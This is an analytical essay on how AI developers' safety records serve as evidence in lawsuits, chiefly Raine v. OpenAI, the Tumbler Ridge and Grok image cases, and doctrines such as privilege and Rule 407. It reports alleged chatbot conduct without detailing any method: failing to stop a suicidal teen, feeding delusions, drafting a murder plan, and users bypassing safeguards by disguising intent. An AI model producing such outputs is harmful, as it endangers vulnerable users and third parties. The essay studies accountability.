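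Whether a documentation duty improves safeguards or only produces paperwork depends largely on which records the law rewards. Staff write policies, frameworks and safety cases to persuade a reader, and a company can improve these documents without changing its safeguards. Staff also generate test outputs, alert queues and timestamps on fixes as they work. A company could falsify these records too, but it would have to keep many entries consistent with one another and would risk a finding of fraud. In the Cox case, account records that staff generated as they worked discredited the company's written policy.

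Even good operational records need a reader with the skill and the incentive to find fault. QinetiQ had access to the Nimrod reports but did not open them, and an experiment in Gujarat found that pollution auditors reported more accurately when factories no longer chose and paid them. If nobody competent reads the records, a duty to keep them puts relatively little burden on a developer, but on the evidence from chemicals and clean air, it probably won't improve safety much.

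## What lawsuits against AI companies have done with safety records

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer's misuse safeguards were adequate. Judges have decided narrower questions, such as whether a chatbot app can count as a product and whether related suits should proceed together. Safety records have mostly appeared in complaints and answers, which set out what each side hopes to prove. How much the records matter depends partly on who was hurt. When a user dies, the family may have the conversations and can argue about what the company should have noticed in them. A stranger hurt by a user often lacks the conversations and must also explain why the company owed her a duty of care.

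### Moderation flags in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the chats on his devices, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, claims negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, and bases much of the case on OpenAI's own monitoring.

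OpenAI's moderation classifier scores text and images for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. By the family's count, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored that Adam was 16. The family alleges that OpenAI could have ended the conversations or sent them to human reviewers but chose not to use these measures for self-harm. To show that refusing was feasible, they point out that ChatGPT will not reproduce the full text of a copyrighted book.

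Safety flags on a user's messages are mainly evidence of notice, meaning that the company knew or should have known of the danger. Most flags are false alarms, so one proves little, but hundreds on the same account are much stronger evidence. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless messages. A user who sends 300 harmless messages a day would set off about two false alarms a week, and 20 in a week would be almost impossible by chance. But a novelist writing about suicide might reach 20 because the subject would keep triggering the classifier, so someone would have to read the chats to tell whether the danger was real. A jury could reasonably find that a careful company would have had someone read them. However, in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, the suicide prevention expert Shelby Rowe warns that human moderation would raise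 privacy concerns.

The timing of the scores also matters. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's crisis in real time. If OpenAI stored the scores as he typed, they are good evidence of notice. But outside developers can also use the classifier, through the Moderation API. If the family's lawyers ran the chats through it after his death, the scores prove only that OpenAI had a tool that could have spotted the danger. That would still help to prove breach, since using an existing tool takes less work than inventing one. OpenAI's internal logs, if produced in discovery, should establish when the scores were generated.

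The classifier also seems to have missed the most important image, Adam's last photograph, which showed a noose. The family says the photograph scored 0 percent for self-harm risk. This suggests the safeguard was poor, but it also lets OpenAI argue that the classifier gave no warning about that photograph. The family responds that the conversation contained the warning, because ChatGPT replied that it knew what Adam was asking.

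### One week of safety testing

The complaint's other main subject is how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The family alleges that Altman moved the launch up to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. When staff asked for more time to red-team the model, Altman allegedly overruled them. The complaint relies on press reports and on remarks by employees, one of whom said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

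The Tech Justice Law Project makes the same allegation in the Michael Lines complaint, a later suit against OpenAI. Repeating the allegation adds no support if every complaint relies on the same press reports. The company's internal test plans, emails and calendars would be much better evidence.

Proving that OpenAI rushed the tests would help the family show breach, but it would still have to show that longer tests would have made a difference. Some of the quoted criticism came from OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks, so another month of that team's work might have revealed nothing about suicidal teenagers.

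The family has a stronger argument from the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025. It suggests that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single questions, and that the model had scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several exchanges, the score fell to 73.5 percent. A test that resembled Adam's use of the product would therefore have found failures in more than a quarter of cases. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because the longer conversations may also have contained harder requests. But the family can use them to point to a specific test that OpenAI could have run, which is much more useful to a jury than a complaint that a week was too short.

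On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging it had learned "over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Dated test reports would show whether staff knew this before April 2025. If they did, the company kept offering a product with a known weakness. If they learned it later, the family would have to argue that proper testing would have revealed it sooner.

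The family also relies on OpenAI's rules for its models. According to the complaint, the 2022 rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced this requirement with instructions to let users feel heard, not to end the conversation, and not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. eWeek reports that the family's amended complaint raised the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. This change could affect punitive damages.

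These rules are good evidence of what OpenAI decided, but weaker evidence of what caused the death. According to the complaint, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. That increase is consistent with the February change making ChatGPT more dangerous, but also with Adam's condition getting worse for other reasons. To connect the change to his death, the family would need records of when OpenAI changed the model itself and how its answers differed before and after.

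### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered in November 2025, arguing that GPT-4o had passed its safety tests before release, that Adam had broken the rules for using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had not caused his death. No court has ruled on these defences.

A passed test is evidence of care only if it covered the danger in question. In a separate post from October 2025, OpenAI described its safety measures for suicide and self-harm as "longstanding" and added emotional reliance on AI to the standard tests for future models. The Raines blame that kind of reliance for isolating their son. GPT-4o could therefore have passed every standard test while having the weakness they describe.

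OpenAI's strongest record is Adam's conversation with ChatGPT. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, by OpenAI's account, ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. He had also told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he had reached out to had ignored him. The referrals bear on breach because they suggest a safeguard was working, and his history bears on causation.

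But the referrals also help the family prove notice. If ChatGPT recommended help more than 100 times, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that its systems could not detect the danger. The dispute would then be about whether repeating the same advice was a reasonable response to a user who kept returning to the subject.

OpenAI blamed Adam's death partly on misuse and "unforeseeable use" (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). The company said that he should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures. OpenAI also claimed that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to behave.

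This part of *Raine* most resembles a misuse case, because disguising one's purpose to get a forbidden answer is a simple jailbreak. Red-team reports would show whether OpenAI's testers had tried the same trick. If they had, the company could hardly call it unforeseeable, and the jury would want to know what it did with the results. Otherwise, the family could argue that any competent tester would have tried it.

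Adam was also OpenAI's customer. The Raines invoke the consumer-expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and that test suits their claim better than it would suit a claim over harm to someone who was not a customer.

Both sides say the full transcripts support them. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family quoted the chats selectively. The company filed the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them, and added in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

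### Twelve cases before one judge

Before any jury could hear *Raine*, other plaintiffs asked to have their suits against OpenAI handled together with it, and OpenAI agreed. The Raines opposed the request, but Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on February 3, 2026, grouping *Raine* with 11 other cases. His order, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all twelve until the court system assigned a judge to run them. During the pause, nobody could file motions to force disclosure or challenge the complaints, but the parties still had to discuss unresolved document requests.

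Handling the cases jointly could eventually give plaintiffs better safety records. The lawyers who requested it pointed out that their cases concerned the same version of ChatGPT and would involve terabytes of electronic data. One search of OpenAI's GPT-4o testing files could serve every family, including those that could not have paid for it alone. But the Raines may have to wait for the newer cases before they get the first ruling on their evidence.

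More of these cases are still being filed. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits on behalf of the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who killed himself, and two adults who say ChatGPT made them psychotic. It expects the suits to join the same proceeding. Because the two adults are alive, they can testify about how they used the product, which may help a jury interpret the logs.

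One of the original twelve cases concerns harm to somebody other than the user. First County Bank sued as executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. The Raines could search their own son's devices, but Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the full conversations, so the estate has to rely largely on extracts that her son posted online. The conversations are relevant to causation in both cases, but someone suing over harm to a third party may not see them until discovery.

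Another suit over the same deaths is in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it while the California cases continued, ruling that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not address whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

### The Florida State and Tumbler Ridge shootings

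In the Florida State University case, OpenAI's 2026 motion to dismiss argues that the company didn't know the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, Law360 reports. The key records are therefore the gunman's chats and any results from OpenAI's monitoring of them before the attack. If the classifiers flagged nothing, OpenAI has a better argument that it had no notice. But if the chats combined questions about weapons with questions about a crowded campus, the plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have noticed, and the lack of flags would then support her claim of breach.

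The judge will probably not weigh any of this when ruling on the motion. If the judge agrees that OpenAI owed no duty of care, no one will weigh it later either. If OpenAI loses the motion, the plaintiff can ask for the logs in discovery.

The suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, rest on a much stronger record. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account, and the company banned it in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. OpenAI has said it considered going to the police but did not see evidence of a credible and imminent plan. The company therefore can't argue that it missed the danger entirely, and the dispute is about how specific its knowledge was and what it should have done with it.

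A judge will first have to decide whether OpenAI had any duty to tell the police. The closest precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens a particular person may have to take reasonable steps to protect that person. Plaintiffs can argue that a company that reads and bans a dangerous account is in a similar position. OpenAI can answer that it is not a therapist, that it has hundreds of millions of users, and that nobody had named a victim. In 1991, a Florida appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* even for psychiatrists, so the plaintiffs' argument may be harder to make in the Florida State case.

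If OpenAI had a duty, the record of its decision not to call the police becomes the main evidence of whether it breached that duty. The record should show what the reviewers read, what standard they applied and whether anybody disagreed. A jury could also judge how good a safeguard the ban was, since OpenAI later disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account. Records of how the company looked for returning users would show whether its failure to catch that account was understandable or due to an obvious gap.

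Causation remains difficult to prove even with these records. Police had already visited the shooter's home over mental-health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. OpenAI can argue that one more report would have changed nothing, while the plaintiffs can argue that the police had lacked evidence of violent plans, which a report would have given them. OpenAI's files can show what it would have told the police, but evidence of how the police would likely have responded has to come from police records and testimony.

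### A murder plot in North Carolina

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit over an alleged murder plot in North Carolina. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it.

The transcript is the most important record here, and it bears on both breach and causation. If the woman asked openly for a plan, the safeguards failed to block a request that nearly any developer would want blocked, and OpenAI's test results for such requests would show whether it should have expected the failure. If she had to invent a pretext, OpenAI can argue that she defeated a reasonable precaution. A history of flags would be evidence of notice, as in *Raine*.

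The allegation about her delusions could make causation easier to prove than in an ordinary misuse case. A criminal who already has a plan can often get the missing details elsewhere, but a person may not have had a plan at all if chats with ChatGPT hadn't convinced her that she was in danger. OpenAI would want evidence of what she believed before she started using ChatGPT, much as it has relied on Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts.

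### Sexual images made with Grok

The suits against Elon Musk's company xAI involve a simpler kind of record. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X got xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued in January 2026, alleging that Grok kept producing such images of her after she complained. Other women have filed proposed class actions.

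Users often made their requests in public posts, and Grok replied with the image, so these plaintiffs can use the posts to show who asked for what and when, without reconstructing a private conversation. The image itself is the injury, so most of the dispute over whether the model made a difference disappears. Causation is therefore much easier to prove than in the shooting cases, although xAI can still blame the users who made the requests.

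Complaint logs and pre-release tests of the image editor matter more. Complaint logs bear on notice, because a victim's report tells the company about a particular person and a particular kind of image. If Grok produced another such image of that person the next day, the delay would be evidence of breach, as a slow fix would be after a reported jailbreak. Pre-release tests also bear on breach. Many of the requests were simply to undress somebody, so even a short red-team exercise should have found the problem.

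In mid-January X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Courts often bar plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove earlier carelessness, but they may admit it to show that the fix was feasible if the company disputes this. The date when engineers did the work would then matter as much as the date when X announced it.

### Eight states allege deception

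On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main claim is that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not.

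Under state consumer protection law, an attorney general can generally seek penalties for a deceptive claim without proving that it injured a particular person, as a negligence plaintiff must. A company whose safeguards were as good as any in the industry could still face penalties if they were worse than it had claimed. The most useful evidence would be a public record and an internal record from the same period that contradict each other.

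Some of the states' evidence resembles the Raines'. The states allege that OpenAI rushed successive releases with too little safety testing, that users can easily get around some of its guardrails, and that warnings from insiders should have alerted it to the dangers. They also allege that it broke a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. A misuse victim would find it hard to use that pledge in a negligence claim, because she would have to show that the missing research would have stopped the criminal. In a deception case, the state can compare the pledge with the company's computing records.

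The harms alleged in the complaints include help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, and the states quote the company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Records of misuse safeguards are less relevant to those allegations, which concern what agents do against their users' wishes.

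Florida had already sued in June. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes the 83-page complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Courts in nine states could now examine many of the same statements and tests, and may disagree about them.

### What juries did with social media research

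No jury has yet decided a comparable case against an AI developer, but two juries reached verdicts against social media companies on consecutive days in March 2026. In one case, New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers its platforms posed to children. Jurors heard employees' internal warnings about child exploitation alongside the company's public assurances, and ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Stan argues that lawyers are now using the same approach against AI companies, and the eight states' complaints fit that description well.

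The second case, in Los Angeles, is closer to *Raine*. A young woman claimed that the design of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Her lawyers presented internal messages and research, including Project Myst, a Meta survey that found parental supervision did little to curb teenagers' compulsive use. The jurors found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the danger. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

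The punitive award required a finding of malice, oppression or fraud, so the jurors must have concluded that the companies did something worse than overlook a risk. Internal documents are the obvious basis for that conclusion, but the jurors also heard from executives, experts and the plaintiff herself, so nobody can be sure how much weight they gave the research. The companies said they would appeal.

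Both juries treated what employees had written as evidence of what the company knew, and records showing that staff had studied a danger did not protect the company from liability. That should worry a developer that never fixed a weakness its red team had described. The verdicts are a less reliable guide to cases like the Florida State shooting, because the Los Angeles plaintiff was a user whose claim did not involve a third person's crime.

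The Los Angeles verdict against Meta is relevant to OpenAI's defense in *Raine*. Meta blamed the plaintiff's troubles on her family life, but the jurors still found that its negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. California law doesn't require it to be the only factor. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts would therefore defeat his parents' claim only if jurors decided that ChatGPT was not a substantial factor in his death.

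## Whether fear of lawsuits stops companies from testing and keeping records

In the social media trials, the companies' own research helped the plaintiffs, so an AI developer might conclude that it should do less research. Ramakrishnan considers this incentive a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits to govern AI. Test records can prove that a company took care, but they may also help a victim prove causation and show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

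### When ignorance is cheaper

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a new model has a serious weakness, which criminals would use to do $50 million of damage. A test that would reveal it costs $1 million, and a fix costs $15 million. If the developer never tests, victims will struggle to prove their case, so it expects to pay only $10 million for an attack. If it finds the weakness and does nothing, it will owe the full $50 million plus punitive damages, so it would rather pay for the fix. Its expected costs are

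without the test: 0.4 × $10 million = $4 million

with the test: $1 million + 0.4 × $15 million = $7 million

A developer that cares only about money will not test its model, even though testing would spare victims an expected $20 million of harm. Testing is cheaper for the developer only if it expects to pay more than $17.5 million for an attack on an untested model. Negligence law raises that expected payment somewhat, because a jury can find that failing to test was itself careless.

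Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test or report. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regulation for AI, though the new laws in California, New York and Illinois now provide some. He thinks it unwise to assume that AI companies are much more selfless than other makers of dangerous products, though he doesn't assume they are purely selfish.

Publishing a model's weights can similarly help a developer avoid liability, because victims struggle to prove causation without usage logs. Under negligence law, the developer must weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release careless. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would remove this reason not to publish. Strict liability would also leave in place much of the penalty for knowing about a risk, because courts could still award punitive damages.

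The law professor Wendy Wagner had described the problem in the chemical industry decades earlier, in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). She reported that no toxicity research was available for over 80 percent of chemicals in commerce, and partly blamed tort law. A victim needs scientific evidence that a chemical can cause her illness, and there is usually none if the manufacturer has done no research. Wagner calls the result "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that does the research may give plaintiffs that evidence, and even an exemplary testing programme doesn't reliably protect the manufacturer. Some states accept state-of-the-art research as a complete defence, but plaintiffs can typically sue elsewhere.

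The 80 percent figure doesn't show how much of the ignorance was due to fear of lawsuits, because Wagner also blames markets and regulators. She writes mostly about diseases that appear decades after exposure, and acknowledges that the argument may not hold when the harm is immediate and its cause is easier to prove. Many AI cases are like this. A transcript in which a model writes a worm is good evidence of what the model can do, whether or not the developer tested it. Ignorance would protect a developer better where outsiders can't test the safeguard, as with the review of flagged accounts.

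Avoiding testing for fear of lawsuits can also backfire. The makers of silicone breast implants had tested them poorly, and Wagner notes that two thirds of the verdicts against them included punitive damages.

### How jurors react to a cost-benefit memo

A company that studies a danger and then decides against a fix is in a worse position. In 1994 a six-year-old boy died when he was thrown from a Chrysler minivan whose rear door had opened in a crash. Chrysler had studied the door latch and calculated that a better one would cost $100,000 in tooling plus 50 cents per vehicle. The jury imposed $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later overturned. The economist Kip Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a child's death and ignore how unlikely the accident was and how many vehicles would need the part.

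In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a scenario about a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk. Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. Penalties were higher when the company had followed government practice and put a higher value on each life, apparently because participants used that value as a starting point for their award. A careful company could therefore face a larger penalty than one that had put a lower value on life.

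In two later experiments, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost, though the size of the award depended on how the lawyers presented the analysis. Model jury instructions designed to correct the problem did not help. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that state judges did better than jurors in a separate comparison.

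These results pose a problem for negligence law, because the mock jurors punished the kind of comparison that the Hand formula requires. But the participants in the 2000 study answered individually, whereas real jurors deliberate after hearing both sides. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, alleges "avoidance, error and overreaching" in a related book that Viscusi co-wrote. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court declined to rely on the mock-jury research on punitive damages because Exxon had funded part of it.

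The experiments also have little bearing on an ordinary red-team report that leads to a fix. They are more relevant to a memo in which a developer accepts a known weakness because the fix would cost too much or block too many harmless requests. AI developers have to make such decisions whenever they choose how sensitive a classifier should be. The safety case that Clymer and colleagues drafted accepts a set amount of expected harm, which could look very bad to a victim's family.

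### Words to avoid and chats that disappear

Companies that fear lawsuits may keep investigating dangers but write less about them. General Motors is the best-known example. For years its engineers failed to fix an ignition switch that could slip out of position, shut off the engine and disable the airbags. In 2014 regulators fined the company $35 million for not reporting the defect. They also published a 2008 staff presentation that listed words to avoid and suggested writing "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

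Viscusi (2015) argues in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that GM's silence was probably a reaction to earlier lawsuits. In the 1970s and 1980s, the big American carmakers wrote detailed analyses of safety and cost, and plaintiffs' lawyers used them in court. One such analysis contributed to a $4.8 billion punitive award against GM in 1999, which the trial judge later cut to about $1.1 billion. In 2014, a 315-page report that GM had commissioned on the switch mentioned no safety studies. Staff used the term "GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting to a step that nobody intended to take.

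The timing fits Viscusi's explanation, but it would also fit a simple reluctance to pay for recalls. Avoiding the word "defect" did little to protect GM. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, the company paid $900 million to resolve a criminal case, and the list itself became embarrassing evidence.

A court can let a jury hold missing records against a company. In Epic Games's antitrust suit over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had let employees decide which internal chats to preserve, although the system deleted most one-to-one chats after 24 hours by default. He told the jury that it could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found for Epic. In a separate case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company in 2024 for how far it went to "avoid creating a paper trail", but did not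 sanction it.

The duty to preserve records generally begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so a developer that deletes its jailbreak logs after a victim complains risks the same instruction to the jury. The duty covers only records that exist. A developer therefore doesn't breach it by failing to write up an investigation, though the jury may still think the developer careless.

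### Breach investigators who write no report

The most direct evidence of how lawyers affect safety records comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, insurers, technical investigators and others who deal with data breaches. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

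When lawyers did allow a report, they often edited it heavily. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several tried to keep recommendations out, because a client that followed only three of nine written recommendations would look careless after the next breach. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the client's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be documented. Investigators complained that these practices made it harder for a company's technical staff to learn from a breach or persuade managers to pay for better security.

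If AI developers behaved the same way, a company would investigate a jailbreak by phone and log the fix but not why the safeguard failed. A new employee who encountered a similar jailbreak a year later would have to repeat the investigation.

The interviews give much less cause for alarm about testing before a breach. Lawyers knew they could seldom keep such tests secret, and some softened the wording or left a bad report in draft. But most of the people interviewed thought the danger of companies testing less was more theoretical than real, because the benefits of finding weaknesses far outweighed the legal risk. This is the closest evidence available on red-teaming, and it suggests that fear of lawsuits distorts what companies write after a failure more than it stops them from looking for weaknesses beforehand. However, the evidence is only what people in the business said about themselves.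 Schwarcz and colleagues did not measure how much testing companies did, or whether those without reports suffered more breaches.

### When red-team work is privileged

American law offers two ways to keep a report from a plaintiff. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including some communications with experts who help the lawyer give it. Work-product protection covers documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit, though a court can order disclosure of the factual parts if the other side has a substantial need for them. Neither protects the underlying facts, so an engineer can't refuse to say whether a model wrote malware merely because she told a lawyer about it.

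After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans in 2019, Capital One tried to use work-product protection to withhold a report on the breach by the security firm Mandiant. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for help with breaches, but after the theft its outside lawyers signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same work and report to them. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs the report because the bank had not shown that Mandiant would have written anything substantially different if no lawsuit had been likely. Capital One had also first paid for the work out of a business budget, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

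Other courts have ruled similarly. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* describes a 2021 case against the law firm Clark Hill, in which a judge found that the "true objective" of a breach report was to get a security firm's expertise, not legal advice. The blog post *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) reports a law firm's advice to assume that privilege will not cover communications with breach investigators.

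A red-team exercise before a model's release is even harder to protect as privileged. *Privilege and Protection in Cybersecurity* (2019) considers whether a lawyer was involved in pre-breach work and whether its predominant purpose was legal advice. Developers red-team models to decide whether to release them, improve their classifiers and write system cards, and would need to do so even if nobody could sue. Copying a lawyer into the emails would not change that purpose. A company has a much better claim to privilege if, after a victim sues, its lawyers hire a separate team to find out whether her account is technically possible. In 2015 a court protected a report of this kind in a case against the retailer Target, which had commissioned another investigation for ordinary business purposes.

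Even when privilege applies, it limits how a developer can defend itself. A developer generally cannot tell a jury that it tested thoroughly and then refuse to produce the tests. In federal court, if it deliberately discloses a privileged document, it may also have to disclose others on the same subject that in fairness should be considered with it. Suppose that lawyers commissioned five red-team exercises, and four of them broke the safeguards. The developer could not expect to show the jury only the fifth. It could keep all five secret, but it would then have to prove its care with other records.

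In *Raine*, OpenAI's answer to the complaint relies on what the company calls state-of-the-art testing of GPT-4o, including tests related to users' mental health. The family can therefore argue that OpenAI must produce the details of those tests, including any that went badly.

### Fixing a jailbreak after the harm

A developer might also worry that fixing a jailbreak will look like an admission that the old safeguard was inadequate. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to remove this worry. If a defendant takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning, but can still use it for other purposes.

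Suppose a developer receives a report of a jailbreak on March 1, a criminal uses the jailbreak against a hospital on March 8, and the developer deploys a new classifier on March 15. In federal court, the hospital cannot use the new classifier as proof that the old one was inadequate. It can still tell the jury that the developer had known about the jailbreak for a week before the attack. If the developer claims that no classifier could have stopped the attack, the hospital can use the new one to rebut that. If the developer forgot to install the new classifier in one of its products, and a criminal used that product to harm a second victim on March 20, the rule would not stop that victim from using the new classifier as evidence, because the developer deployed it before the injury.

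Rule 407 also protects the fix better than the investigation. Many federal courts treat a report on what went wrong as separate from the repair, so jurors might see the engineers' explanation of the jailbreak without hearing about the new classifier. The rule doesn't limit discovery, so the hospital's lawyers could still obtain records of the fix.

California's rule is narrower. It bars evidence of later repairs only when used to prove "negligence or culpable conduct", and in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that the rule does not apply to strict product liability. The plaintiff blamed the crash of his off-road vehicle on its aluminium gearbox, which the manufacturer later replaced with a malleable iron one. The court let the jury hear about the change. It thought it unrealistic to expect a mass producer to refuse to improve a product, and risk many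 more lawsuits, just because one plaintiff might use the improvement as evidence.

The difference matters for the suits against OpenAI because some are in California's courts and others are in federal court. If the company strengthened a safeguard after a death, plaintiffs in San Francisco Superior Court could use the change to support a strict liability claim, as long as the court treated ChatGPT as a product, but plaintiffs in federal court could not. In a California case with both strict liability and negligence claims, the judge could tell jurors to consider the change only for strict liability, though jurors may find that hard to do.

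The reasoning in *Ault* seems sound for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. A developer that left a known jailbreak open would face claims from more victims, punitive damages and perhaps lost sales, so few would refuse to fix it for fear of how the fix might look in court. Developers have more reason to avoid writing down why the fix was needed.

### Compulsory records

One remedy is to increase the liability of companies that don't test their products. Wagner proposed that if a manufacturer had not done a minimum set of tests, courts should presume that its product caused the victim's illness. The victim would have to show only that the testing was inadequate, that she was exposed to the product in normal or foreseeable use, and that the product might cause her kind of illness. The manufacturer could still try to prove that the product was harmless. In the earlier example,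 such a rule could easily raise the cost of an attack on an untested model above $17.5 million.

Courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof without a statute telling them to. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, in violation of safety rules. Nobody saw how it happened. California's supreme court made the hotel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. In an AI case, usage logs are the closest substitute for a witness. If a statute required developers to keep these logs and a developer didn't, a victim could argue that the developer should have to prove its violation did not cause the harm.

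Compulsory records help plaintiffs who would otherwise have no evidence, and they hurt plaintiffs only a little, by letting a developer point to its compliance as some evidence of care. Wagner's version would hurt victims much more, because it would also give manufacturers immunity if they had done a comprehensive set of tests and found the product safe. That immunity may be tolerable for a chemical, whose properties stay the same, but it would be a bad rule for an AI safeguard, since a new jailbreak can appear a week after the tests. In a later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner still argued that liability rules should make companies disclose what they know and investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

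A duty to keep records also leaves the company to decide what it investigates. For serious data breaches, Schwarcz and colleagues suggest tools that would automatically preserve server logs and other technical evidence, separately from the company's own investigation, and make that evidence available to plaintiffs. A similar tool for AI could save the criminal's conversation and the classifier version.

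### Protected incident reports

In aviation, the US government has tried to encourage candour by limiting how reports of mistakes can be used against the people who file them. Pilots and other staff can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an unintentional violation that the pilot reported within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Passengers lose very little, because the protection applies only to the regulator's penalties and an injured person can still sue.

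A federal statute bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report on an accident's probable cause in a suit for damages, though they can use the investigators' factual findings. Plaintiffs therefore lose the Board's analysis and must pay their own experts to explain what those facts mean.

Hospitals have stronger protection. Under a 2005 federal law, a hospital's analysis of a medical error is privileged if it was prepared for an outside patient safety organisation. The patient's medical record is not privileged, so the patient can learn what the staff did, but perhaps not why the hospital thought the error happened. This gives hospitals a reason to put as much as possible in the protected file. In 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that hospitals could not use the federal law to withhold records of errors that state law required them to keep.

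A similar scheme for AI could let developers send their analysis of a jailbreak to a neutral body, which would warn other companies. Victims would still have access to the prompts, outputs and timestamps but would lose access to the developer's analysis, a considerable loss for anyone who can't find an independent expert on classifiers. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and exempts those reports from public-records requests, but victims can still seek the same information in discovery.

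### A privilege for self-criticism

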